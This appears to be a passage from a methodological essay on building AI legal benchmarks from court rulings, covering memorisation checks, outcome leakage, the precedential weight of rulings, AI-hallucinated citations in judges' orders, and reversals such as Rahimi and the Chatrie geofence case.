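For the second check, the builder therefore gives the model the facts exactly as they will appear in the item and asks for the case name, the court and anything else it remembers. If the model names *Pell*, the builder should drop the ruling for this model. The model is more likely to name *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that police may not prolong a finished traffic stop for a dog sniff without reasonable suspicion. That answer is no reason to drop the item, because the model has recalled a relevant precedent and not the label.

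Earlier models did poorly at this kind of identification. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports a test, run with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, of whether models could identify people in anonymized rulings. Even the best models performed poorly, although they did well on anonymized Wikipedia pages. Success was more likely with larger models and longer texts, among other factors, so these results may not hold for current models. The check can also miss recall, because a model may recall the outcome of a case but not its name.

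A builder can look for stored text more directly by asking the model to pick the real wording out of several versions. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) showed models original problems from a public set of American tax problems, each among three rewordings, and corrected for any habit of choosing a particular position. If a model picks the third position 10% of the time when the original isn't there, and 91% of the time when it is, its corrected score is (0.91 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 90%. Their lowest estimates were 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-4o. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rewordings, so a strong model might spot the human-written original by its style. A model may also recognise the text of a ruling without remembering who won.

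For the third check, the builder changes the facts of *Pell* so that the officer asks to look in the boot while still writing the ticket, the question adds no time to the stop, and the driver freely agrees. The officer no longer prolongs the stop, so the answer under the Fourth Amendment should change from "yes, a violation" to "no". The builder should also make a change that doesn't matter, such as replacing the power tools with bicycles, to check that the model doesn't change its answer at random.

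Kordjamshidi and colleagues used the same idea on their tax problems. They altered the amounts in the problems, the numbers in the tax rules, or both, and used a computer program to work out the new answers. The models were given the rules. On 100 yes-or-no questions that required calculation, GPT-5.1 fell from 97% on the originals to 85% with altered problems, 84% with altered rules and 73% with both. GPT-4.1, which had shown much less sign of having stored the originals, scored 80% on them and between 81% and 84% on the altered versions. On problems that needed no calculation, rewording the text without changing its meaning lowered no model's score by more than three points.

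This pattern fits the idea that some models had partly memorized the original questions, but the altered questions may also have been harder. False statements in the altered questions gave a tax bill only 1% to 5% away from the correct one, so a small arithmetic error could produce a wrong answer.

The third check is harder to use in constitutional law. A program can recalculate a tax bill, but no court has ruled on the altered version of *Pell*. The builder has to supply the new answer, and should therefore choose a change that falls under a settled rule. A model that still answers "violation" may not be recalling *Pell*, but may instead have learned to associate long roadside conversations with unlawful searches. A correct answer to the altered version doesn't rule out recall, because the model may have answered the original from memory and then reasoned about the new facts.

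The fourth check needs a group of similar rulings. The builder might collect 100 traffic-stop rulings from before the model's training cutoff and 100 from after it, with the same share of violations in each. If the model scores much higher on the older rulings, memory is one explanation. If scores are around 75%, though, a gap of up to 12 points could easily be due to chance.

The newer rulings may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison should include more than one model. Ovcharov compared 4,908 decisions from 2023 or earlier with 1,099 from 2025 or later, matching them by task and correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3.0 points lower on the newer decisions. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, whose training data ended too early to include the newer decisions, scored 2.4 and 2.1 points lower. A change in the decisions themselves therefore explains the drop better than memory does.

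Good material for this check is scarce because developers keep moving the training cutoff later. About half of the recent judgments that Raina and colleagues used could still have been in GPT-5.4's training data. They note that testing with older cases that a model can't have seen requires an older model. A model may also know about a case decided after its cutoff, because news reports can describe the dispute, or an earlier ruling in the same case, long before the final decision.

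The model may still remember a ruling that passes all four checks. The procedure is better at finding rulings to reject than at proving that the model doesn't remember the rest.

### When the statement of facts reveals the outcome

A model can also answer correctly without recall or legal reasoning if the test item reveals the result, even when no model has ever seen the ruling. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* reports that many studies that claimed to predict judgments gave the model text that included the verdict, which is the crudest form of this problem. Less obvious clues remain after the verdict is deleted.

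That 2024 article also warns that the available documents may omit part of a case's context, which matters when a test builder cuts text.

The subtler clues come from the judge's account of the facts, which tends to favour the winning side. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that the facts in a judgment are those the judge accepts after hearing the evidence, and that the judge usually settles them only when reaching a decision.

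Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect in 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They used short summaries of the facts written by an AI prompted to leave out the outcome. At least one of two legal experts still found a clue to the result in 289 of 1,128 test claims (25.6%).

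The researchers then trained a simple program to predict whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way, using three-word phrases from the text. It reached an F1 score of 62.27 out of 100. A version that used only 200 suspicious phrases, such as "claimant failed to", reached 56.07. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 using the same summaries.

Some of those 200 phrases are not real giveaways. An AI model chose them, and when two lawyers checked a sample of 30, they agreed on only 73%. One phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, so it may predict success just because such claims often succeed. When Watson and colleagues retrained the program without the 200 phrases, its score fell only to 61.62. They conclude that the remaining text still contains useful information about the merits. Some of the remaining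 score could also come from giveaways that the list missed.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* shows how much models can depend on such clues, although its clues concern the type of court and the form of the decision, not who won. Ovcharov wrote a program that searched the opening of each decision for one of the possible answers. It identified the form of Dutch decisions 96% of the time and the type of French court 84% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 50% and 33% of the time, respectively.

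Ovcharov then replaced those names with a placeholder in the six tasks where the program had beaten the most common answer. Eight of the nine models did significantly worse in at least four of the six. On the form of Dutch decisions, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, which is close to guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 4.2 points on any task. The two models had looked equally good on the Dutch task before the masking, so the names had hidden a large difference between them.

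Ovcharov recommends that test builders publish three figures for each task: the score from always giving the most common answer, the score of a simple word search, and the scores of several models after masking. A builder of constitutional items could publish the same figures, masking words such as "prolonged", "coerced" or "pretext", which often express a judge's conclusion.

The most thorough solution is to take the facts from documents written before the decision, such as the parties' briefs. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which predictions became less accurate when the researchers switched to such documents. Part of that drop may be due to missing information rather than missing clues. Such documents are also rarely available in bulk.

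Cutting too much from a judgment can also make an item unanswerable. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printed material sent to a prisoner, the European Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis because neither side disputed it. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the facts and the relevant law, which did not mention that this point was undisputed. The model instead gave weight to a lower Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, which Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. If an item based on an appeal includes the lower court's decision, the model may likewise follow that court instead of working out the answer.

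The tail-light item needs this kind of editing. Its facts include the sentence "Nothing points to a crime", which is the judge's conclusion on the question that decides whether the officer could prolong the stop. "The driver gives in" likewise suggests that the consent was not free. A fairer item would describe what the officer could see and hear, such as the time of night, the driver's answers and anything visible on the back seat, and would quote what the driver said when agreeing to the search. If the ruling doesn't record those details, the builder has to find them in the police report or the hearing transcript, or choose another case.

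## How much legal weight a lower-court ruling carries

The third premise is that the ruling supplies a correct label. In *State v. Pell*, the invented tail-light case, the label "yes, a violation" could mean that this judge found a violation or that the Constitution forbids what the officer did. The ruling proves the first claim but is only evidence for the second, because the judge may have been wrong.

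A test of constitutional compliance depends on the second claim. A builder who can defend only the first should ask "How did the court rule?", but that question tests how well a model predicts judges' rulings.

### Whom a ruling binds

How strongly a ruling supports the second claim depends roughly on whether other judges have to follow it. Nobody outside the case has to follow a federal trial judge's decision. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a legal treatise saying that such a decision is not binding precedent "even upon the same judge in a different case". Some trial judges have taken a different view. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010), a post on a law professors' blog, describes a ruling in which a federal court in Ohio called itself "bound" by its own earlier judgments. That ruling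 relied on a 1927 decision that mentioned only comity, meaning courtesy between judges, and in the end did not defer to the earlier ruling at issue.

Rulings by state trial courts, such as the one that would have heard *Pell*, generally don't bind other judges either. Another judge on the same court could admit the tools on the same facts, and the label would then depend on which ruling the builder happened to find.

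A published opinion from a federal court of appeals has much more force. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) explains that the first published decision on a question generally binds every federal trial court in the circuit and later three-judge panels there. On a constitutional question, it normally stays binding until the full circuit court or the Supreme Court overrules it. The twelve regional courts of appeals issued 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year, while the Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term. Many questions therefore have no higher authority than a circuit opinion, although another circuit may disagree.

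Most federal appeals end without such an opinion. In the year to 30 September 2025, 85.9% of decisions on the merits were unpublished, according to the latest table from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The share ranged from 61.9% in the First Circuit to 92.2% in the Ninth. Of the 20,885 unpublished decisions, 1,157 came without any comment, so a builder can't tell from them what the court thought of the constitutional argument.

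An "unpublished" opinion is usually available to the public, but the court has chosen not to make it a precedent. A typical example is *United States of America v. Michael Kramer* (Scirica, 2024), a Third Circuit opinion with a note on its first page that it is not binding. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1 (in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 32.1. Citing Judicial Dispositions*, 2026) prevents courts from banning citations to unpublished federal opinions issued since the start of 2007. The rule does not set how much weight these opinions carry, so they are usually persuasive authority at most.

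The weight of a state intermediate court's ruling depends on that state's rules. In California, a published Court of Appeal opinion binds every trial court in the state, but another Court of Appeal panel may disagree with it. State courts must follow the US Supreme Court on the federal Constitution, but most do not consider themselves bound by lower federal courts. A state court and a federal court in the same city can therefore apply different rules to the same kind of traffic stop.

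A state ruling may also concern the state's constitution rather than the federal one. Police in McKinney, Texas, badly damaged Vicki Baker's house while trying to reach a fugitive, and she sued the city for compensation. According to an unpublished opinion by the Fifth Circuit (2026), that court had earlier reversed a finding in her favour under the Fifth Amendment, and the trial court then ruled for her under the Texas Constitution. An item that asks whether the city had to pay needs to name the constitution. Likewise, if the judge in *Pell* had relied on the state constitution, the ruling would not support a label about the Fourth Amendment.

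### When the outcome does not answer the question

Even a binding ruling gives no label for a constitutional question if the court decided the case on another ground. *Camreta* shows how a builder can go wrong by looking only at who won. A child protection worker in Oregon and a deputy sheriff, acting without a warrant, interviewed a girl at school about suspected abuse, and she sued them for damages. Officials in such suits can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying unless they violated a "clearly established" right. The Ninth Circuit found that the interview had violated the Fourth Amendment, but the officials won because the law had not been clearly established at the time.

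A builder who labelled this case by its outcome would record "no violation", the opposite of what the Ninth Circuit found. Copying the Ninth Circuit's finding would also be unsafe, because the Supreme Court later vacated (cancelled) that ruling. By then the girl had moved to Florida and was nearly 18, so the justices held that there was no longer a live dispute. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Important Ruling in Oregon Case* (2011), the vacated ruling has no legal effect. The officials had won, but whether they had acted constitutionally remained open.

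Unlike the Ninth Circuit, courts in many immunity cases never decide whether the claimed right exists. A judge can dismiss the claim just because the right was not clearly established. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that this can happen "again, and again, and again", with officials continuing the same practice each time. From 2001 to early 2009, the Court required judges to answer the constitutional question first. Judges could later choose whether to answer it, so immunity rulings from those earlier years are more likely to contain a usable answer.

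Other cases end because the person suing isn't entitled to a decision. That person must have standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy, and the dispute must remain live until the case ends. In *Daghra v. Hinkley*, an immigration detainee argued that a rule automatically delaying release on bond for up to 90 days violated due process. The delay expired while the case was pending, and the government said the detainee could leave after posting a $35,000 bond. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case as moot, which left the due process question undecided.

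Suppose the judge in *Pell* had admitted the tools, and the jury had also seen security footage of the driver stealing them. Under the harmless-error rule, an appeal court could uphold the conviction because the tools made no difference to the verdict, without deciding whether the officer had broken the law by making the stop. For most constitutional errors, the prosecution has to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not affect the verdict.

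A defendant can also lose the chance to argue the point. The driver's lawyer might never have objected to the delay, or the driver might have given up the right to appeal in a plea deal. In a July 2026 case summarised by Justia (2026), Hunter had waived his right to appeal but challenged an order to take prescribed medication while under supervision after prison. Under a new Supreme Court standard, the Fifth Circuit could disregard the waiver only if enforcing it would leave an obvious and egregious error in place. It found no "blatant" constitutional error and dismissed the appeal. An accurate label for the order would be "not blatantly unconstitutional", which is a much weaker claim than "constitutional".

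Deferential review, in which a court asks only whether an earlier decision was reasonable or clearly wrong, causes the same problem in many prisoners' cases. When a state court has rejected a prisoner's constitutional claim, a federal judge usually can't grant relief unless the state court's decision was unreasonable or contrary to Supreme Court precedent. A prisoner can therefore lose even if the judge thinks the prisoner's rights were violated.

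A preliminary injunction is an order that blocks a law or practice while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, the judge predicts whether the challengers are likely to win and considers matters such as the harm they would suffer by waiting. A judge may refuse one only because there is too little evidence. In February 2026 the full Fifth Circuit lifted an injunction against a Louisiana law that requires schools to display the Ten Commandments. *Appeals Court Allows Louisiana Ten Commandments Displays to Proceed* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the court said it did not yet know how prominent the displays would be or whether teachers would refer to them. A test builder who relied on the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Louisiana’s Ten Commandments in Schools Mandate Can Stand* (2026) might label the law constitutional, although the court had found only that the injunction was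 premature.

Most of these grounds help the government, so "no violation" labels taken from outcomes are especially unreliable. In a conduct item, they could reward an AI agent for repeating something unconstitutional that officials got away with. The builder has to read the opinion and keep only rulings that explicitly answer the constitutional question. Rulings on whether to exclude evidence are a good place to look, because qualified immunity does not apply there. Even these can mislead, because under *Davis v. United States* (2011) a court may admit evidence from an unconstitutional search if the police reasonably relied on binding precedent that allowed the search at the time.

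### Settled rules and new ones

A trial judge's lack of authority matters less when the judge is applying a higher court's existing rule. In *Pell*, the trial judge applied the Supreme Court's rule on prolonged stops from *Rodriguez* and added only the finding that the officer had no ground for suspicion during the extra fifteen minutes. A builder could defend the label by citing *Rodriguez* alone. Many unpublished appeal opinions also apply existing rules, since courts generally save publication for decisions that add something to the law.

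A divided Fifth Circuit sided with Texas over a law that puts the Ten Commandments in classrooms, although the Supreme Court had struck down a similar Kentucky law in *Stone v. Graham* (1980). The Supreme Court has since abandoned the test it used in *Stone*. Bloomberg Law's *Split Fifth Circuit OKs Texas Ten Commandments in Classroom Law* reports that the challengers' lawyer argued that *Stone* still decided the case, while some judges questioned whether it was still good law. If a test item labels the Texas law "constitutional", a model that follows *Stone* gets the item wrong for relying on the Supreme Court's own decision about such displays. The label's authority comes from the Fifth Circuit majority, because no undisputed rule from a higher court supports it.

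Many cases fall somewhere between *Pell* and the Texas case. Kerr's *Fourth Amendment Remedies and Development of the Law* calls Fourth Amendment decisions "notoriously fact-specific". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lower Court Interpretations of Davis v. United States* (2013) points out that relying on a precedent becomes less reasonable as the facts of a new case differ more from those of the precedent. If the driver in *Pell* had been trembling and had given two different accounts of where the car was going, *Rodriguez* would still supply the rule. But two competent judges could differ on whether those signs amount to reasonable suspicion, and the label would again depend on which of them heard the case.

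This defence of lower-court rulings also reduces their role. If *Rodriguez* justifies the label, the builder could invent a traffic stop and apply *Rodriguez* directly. A real ruling still provides facts the builder might not have thought of, and it shows that at least one judge read the rule the same way after hearing both sides. These benefits are useful but smaller than those claimed in the third premise. The items with the safest labels also tend to be easy. A set made up entirely of clear applications of *Rodriguez* would show whether a model knows the rule and can apply it to plain facts, but little about how it handles a close case.

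### AI-made errors in court orders

Some recent rulings also contain material that an AI system made up. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain. The order also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft, which went onto the docket without the usual review.

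An intern's research with ChatGPT led another federal trial judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, to issue an order that summer with case quotations that did not exist, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports. Both judges withdrew their opinions after litigants pointed out the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

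The order that replaced the withdrawn Mississippi order still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist. It went onto the docket on 23 July but was dated 20 July, so a builder who has only one of the two versions can't tell from its date which one it is. Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction that August. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated it and sent the case to a different judge, without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the appeal court did say the law does not stop teachers from discussing Juneteenth or the Ku Klux Klan. That statement could support an item about what the statute means, but not one about whether it is constitutional.

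In state courts, made-up citations can also come from the winning side's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals describes a trial judge's order that refused to reopen a divorce and relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and had apparently drafted the order. The appeals court made no finding on how the cases got into it. Judges in many state courts commonly have lawyers prepare orders (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, 2025).

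The Georgia court normally presumes that trial courts follow the law, but it held that the fake cases rebutted this presumption, so it vacated the order and required a new hearing. It did not say that the wife should have won, and a ruling that cites invented cases can still reach the right result. A builder of test items has the same reason to stop trusting a label taken from such a ruling. An item that copied its facts from the first Mississippi order would also have a flawed scenario, because it would include events for which there was no evidence.

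It is hard to say how many orders have this problem. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Most concern documents filed by lawyers or litigants, and judges often catch the errors, as the judge in *Daghra* did when the government cited a nonexistent Sixth Circuit case. Far fewer errors are known in judges' own orders, but these are found only if somebody checks, and an obscure order has few readers. In July 2025 the federal courts told judges and staff to verify all AI output and to take extreme care with novel legal questions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025).

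Rulings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are very unlikely to contain citations invented by a chatbot, but they have had longer to enter training data. A model is least likely to have memorized rulings issued after its training cutoff, but these are the most at risk of containing AI-made errors. Only a handful of orders with such errors are known, so rejecting every recent ruling would be excessive. A test builder could reasonably take most items from before late 2022 and use newer rulings mainly to compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff.

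For each newer ruling, the builder should look up every case it cites, compare the quotations with the originals and check the docket to see whether the ruling has been replaced. Wingate's chambers now do something similar, attaching a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft. Looking up a citation is enough to expose an invented case, but someone has to read the opinion to find out whether a real case supports the point. The tracker lists 933 matters in which a real case was cited for a point it does not support.

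## When rulings are reversed or courts disagree

A well-reasoned order with genuine citations can still become a bad source for a label if a later court overturns it. A test builder who copied the answer before the reversal will keep grading models against law that no longer applies. Other rulings stand, but a court in another state decides the same question the opposite way, so the correct answer depends on where the scenario takes place.

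### What a later court can do to a ruling

Suppose the prosecution appeals in *Pell* and the appeal court reverses. Whether the label should change depends on the court's reasons. If the court finds that the driver's behaviour gave the officer reasonable suspicion, there was no violation and the label becomes "no". If it instead admits the tools because the officer reasonably relied on a precedent that allowed the delay, the finding of a violation stands and the label should stay the same.

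A court can also vacate a ruling without deciding who was right, as the US Supreme Court did in *Camreta*. The Court often does this after a major decision, vacating rulings in pending cases that raise a related issue and telling the lower courts to reconsider. In a typical order, *Devin Chaney v. United States* (2026), it vacated a Fifth Circuit judgment and sent the case back "for further consideration in light of" *Hunter*, its new decision on appeal waivers, without saying whether Chaney should win. A test item that took its label from the vacated judgment has no valid label until the lower court rules again.

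A stay suspends the effect of a ruling during an appeal. Suppose a trial judge finds that a city's ban on evening protests violates the First Amendment and orders the police to stop enforcing it, and a week later the appeal court stays the order. The stay leaves the judge's finding in place, so a test builder could keep the label "unconstitutional". But judges consider the appeal's chances when they decide on a stay, so the stay suggests that the label may not last. The stay matters immediately in a conduct item, because an AI agent that issued fines under the ban would have been helping the police disobey a court order before the stay, but not after it.

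Overruling differs from these because it happens in another case. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) defines it as a later court's declaration that an earlier decision should no longer be followed as binding precedent. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), for example, the Supreme Court overruled *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), which had barred evidence about the victim's character and the family's suffering from death-penalty sentencing. A trial judge who excluded such evidence in 1988 was following binding law. A test label based on that ruling has misstated current law since 1991, even if no court reversed the judge.

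### Rahimi and the label that expired

Since 1994, federal law has barred people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. Prosecutors in Texas charged Zackey Rahimi under this law, and the trial judge refused to dismiss the case. On 8 June 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld the law. Fifteen days later the Supreme Court decided *Bruen*, which requires the government to justify a gun law by showing that it fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. The Fifth Circuit withdrew its opinion. In 2023 it held the law unconstitutional because the government had not shown such a tradition, according to the official summary of *United States v. Rahimi*. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–1 in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

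Suppose a test builder wrote this item in the summer of 2023: "A court has found that a man poses a credible threat to his former partner and has ordered him to stay away from her. He keeps a pistol at home. Does the Second Amendment allow Congress to make that a crime?" The label would have been "no", based on a published opinion of a federal court of appeals. A model might have answered "yes" and pointed to early American laws that let judges restrain people who threatened others. That answer would have been scored as wrong, although the Supreme Court later upheld the law with much the same argument. Even though the label came from an appeals court ruling that was binding in three states, rather than from an obscure trial court, it was wrong within about a year and a half.

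If the test is meant to measure what the Constitution allows, the Supreme Court's decision shows that the label was already wrong in 2023. If it is meant to measure the law that courts in Texas had to apply on a given day, the label was right until 21 June 2024. The item was about the Second Amendment and gave no place or date, so most readers would take it to be about what the Constitution allows.

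Changing the label from "no" to "yes" is correct only if the Supreme Court's holding covers the item's facts. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Rahimi*, the government may temporarily disarm people whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to someone's physical safety. The law also applies to people under orders that forbid the use of force but include no such finding, and the Court did not decide whether that part is constitutional. If the item had left out the court's finding, the Supreme Court's ruling would not have settled its answer.

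The decision also put labels for other cases in doubt. In 2023 the Third Circuit had ruled that the government could not apply another part of the same statute, which bans people with serious convictions from having guns, to a man who had lied to get food stamps. SCOTUSblog's *Garland v. Range* records that the Supreme Court vacated this ruling on 2 July 2024 in light of *Rahimi*. In December the Third Circuit ruled for the man again. A builder who had treated the vacatur as a reversal and changed the label would have had to change it back.

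### What reversal rates can and cannot tell a builder

The cases that appellate courts review are not a random sample of rulings, so reversal rates are not a reliable estimate of how many labels are wrong. The federal judiciary's figures have long shown that fewer than one in ten appeals to the courts of appeals ends in reversal, while the Supreme Court overturns the ruling below in about seven of every ten cases it hears.

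The justices choose their cases, and they have little reason to use one of their few places each year on a ruling they agree with. They often step in because lower courts disagree, which means some of those courts must be wrong. The 70% figure therefore mostly reflects which cases the justices pick. Applying it to the thousands of appeal rulings they never review would greatly exaggerate the number of errors.

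The rate for ordinary appeals is also hard to interpret, because the losing side decides whether to appeal. Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, followed 8,038 civil trials in 46 large American counties. Only 549 led to a completed appeal. The appeal courts reversed in 41.5% of defendants' appeals and 21.5% of plaintiffs' appeals. Reversals came to only about 2% of all the trials. That figure would be the error rate if every unappealed judgment were correct, while the rates among appeals would apply to all the trials if people appealed at random. Both assumptions are implausible. The trials were also mostly about matters such as injuries and contracts, so the numbers don't carry over to constitutional rulings.

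The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that a ruling was right, because people leave wrong rulings alone for many reasons. A losing party may run out of money or settle. A defendant who loses a motion to exclude evidence often pleads guilty and gives up the appeal, and in *Pell* the prosecutor might drop a case about power tools rather than pay for an appeal. The parties in *Kitzmiller* left a famous constitutional ruling unreviewed, and far more obscure rulings also go unreviewed.

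A ruling that survives an appeal may still be wrong on the constitutional question, since the appeal court may have deferred to the trial judge or found the error harmless. A reversal may also concern a different question, such as the length of a sentence. To estimate how many of a test's labels are wrong, its builder would do better to have several constitutional lawyers decide a random sample of the cases without seeing how the courts ruled. Their disagreements would also show which items have no clear answer.

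### Smith, Chatrie and the geofence warrant

Police use a geofence warrant when they know where and when a crime took place but have no suspect. The warrant orders a company to hand over data on phones that were nearby. Google, the main recipient, answered in stages. It first gave the police anonymous locations for every phone inside the area, then more data on the phones the police picked out, and finally the names of a few users.

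Police in Virginia used a geofence warrant after a man robbed a credit union in 2019. It covered a circle with a 150-metre radius for an hour around the robbery. Google's first list had 19 users. The police narrowed it to nine and then to three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. In Mississippi, postal inspectors had failed for nine months to identify the men who robbed a mail driver. They then used a geofence warrant to find Jamarr Smith and another suspect.

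Both cases raised two constitutional questions. The first was whether getting the data was a "search", since otherwise the Fourth Amendment did not apply. The second was whether, if it was a search, the warrant rested on good grounds for suspicion and described precisely what the police could look for. A third question was whether the prosecution could use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid. The good-faith exception usually allows this if officers reasonably relied on the warrant. The table shows how the courts answered.

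| Date | Court | Was it a search? | Was the warrant valid? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Trial court, *Chatrie* | Yes, by implication | No | Yes |
| July 2024 | Fourth Circuit panel, *Chatrie* | No | Not decided | Yes |
| August 2024 | Fifth Circuit, *Smith* | Yes | No | Yes |
| April 2025 | Full Fourth Circuit, *Chatrie* | Evenly divided | Not decided | Yes |
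| June 2026 | Supreme Court, *Chatrie* | Yes | Left to the Fourth Circuit | Left to the Fourth Circuit |

The defendants lost in all four lower-court rulings, so a builder who looked only at who won would not notice that these courts disagreed. Fifteen of the 16 lower-court judges who considered excluding the evidence against Chatrie declined to do so, according to the National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026). Those 16 judges were nevertheless deeply divided on the Fourth Amendment.

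The three Fifth Circuit judges in *United States of America versus Jamarr Smith* (King, 2024) openly disagreed with the Fourth Circuit. The Fourth Circuit had compared the location data to a record of one short trip and said Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. The Fifth Circuit replied that even a snapshot can reveal a visit to a clinic or a place of worship, and that people who tap "yes" on a phone prompt hardly know what they are agreeing to. It also held that no geofence warrant could be valid, because Google had to search all 592 million accounts with location tracking switched on to answer one, without a named suspect. Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr wrote in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants* (Kerr, 2024) that the decision created splits on two issues.

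The direct conflict between the two circuits lasted only twelve weeks. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. Chatrie* records that the full Fourth Circuit agreed to rehear the case on 1 November 2024. Under that court's rules, this cancelled the panel's opinion. The rehearing produced no replacement, because seven judges thought there had been a search, seven thought not, and the chief judge relied on good faith alone. The Defender Services Office's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Geofence Warrant, But Can’t Agree On Reason* (2025) reports 126 pages of separate opinions, none of them precedent, and a single precedential sentence upholding the result. A test builder who found the panel opinion in a database and missed the rehearing would have based a label on an opinion with no authority. The Fourth Circuit likewise vacated the panel's opinions in *Bryant v. Stephan*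 and then divided equally.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the first question on 29 June 2026, holding by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes, which made them more revealing than the phone-company records in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, but the majority answered that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police find out. Five justices relied on reasonable expectations of privacy, while the sixth, Neil Gorsuch, treated the data as Chatrie's own papers or effects.

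The Court vacated the Fourth Circuit's judgment and left it to decide whether the warrant had been valid at each stage. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held that the later stages were unlawful because the police chose whose data to examine more closely without involving a judge. Chatrie has since asked the Fourth Circuit to find the search unconstitutional (Quinlan, *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards*, 2026). In October the court scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the courts will admit the evidence under the good-faith exception, in which case Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory.

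One day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court vacated geofence rulings by the Eleventh Circuit and Texas's highest criminal court and sent the cases back for reconsideration (Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026)). It did not vacate *Smith*, which it had declined to hear in November 2025. That refusal didn't endorse *Smith*, since the Court turns away most cases without commenting on their merits. *Smith*'s ban on all geofence warrants therefore still binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, although it is in tension with the Supreme Court's instruction to examine Chatrie's warrant stage by stage.

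Cases like this can also supply items that no model has memorized, if the builder asks before the court rules. In the small experiment in the National Law Review, three commercial legal AI tools received the same briefs and oral argument transcript from *Chatrie* and had to predict the decision. All three predicted that the Court would reverse, two of them by 5–4 and one by 7–2. They were right that Chatrie would win, but the Court vacated instead of reversing, and the vote was 6–3. Anyone who knew only that the Court overturns most rulings it reviews would also have predicted a win for Chatrie. The tools also had the justices' questions at argument and a long public record of the justices' views, which a builder would rarely have for an obscure trial judge.

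### Labelling a question on which courts disagree

*Chatrie* left open whether a court can ever issue a valid geofence warrant, a disputed question that a test might well include. The Fifth Circuit has said no, and the Supreme Court has not answered. A test builder can treat such a question in several ways, and the choice changes what the score measures.

When courts disagree, dropping the item is the safest choice. The remaining items test whether a model knows and applies settled law, not how it deals with uncertainty. Dropping such items can remove a large part of a set built from appeal rulings, because published opinions often deal with points that earlier courts had left open. The builder also has to know about the disagreement to drop the item, which is harder when the rulings are obscure.

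Another option is to name a court and a date, as in "Under the law that bound federal trial courts in Mississippi on 1 September 2024, could a judge issue a geofence warrant?" The label is "no", and a later Supreme Court decision can't make it wrong. Such a question tests whether the model knows the law of a particular place and time. The date should be chosen carefully because the law can change within months. On 1 September 2024 a federal judge in Virginia had to hold that two hours of Google location data involved no search, but by 1 December no circuit precedent settled the matter. A model that gives today's answer to the September question gets the history wrong even though it knows how courts now read the Constitution, so its error would be a poor sign of how it would behave now. For a conduct item, the circuit should be the one where the AI agent works, and the date should be the day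 of the request.

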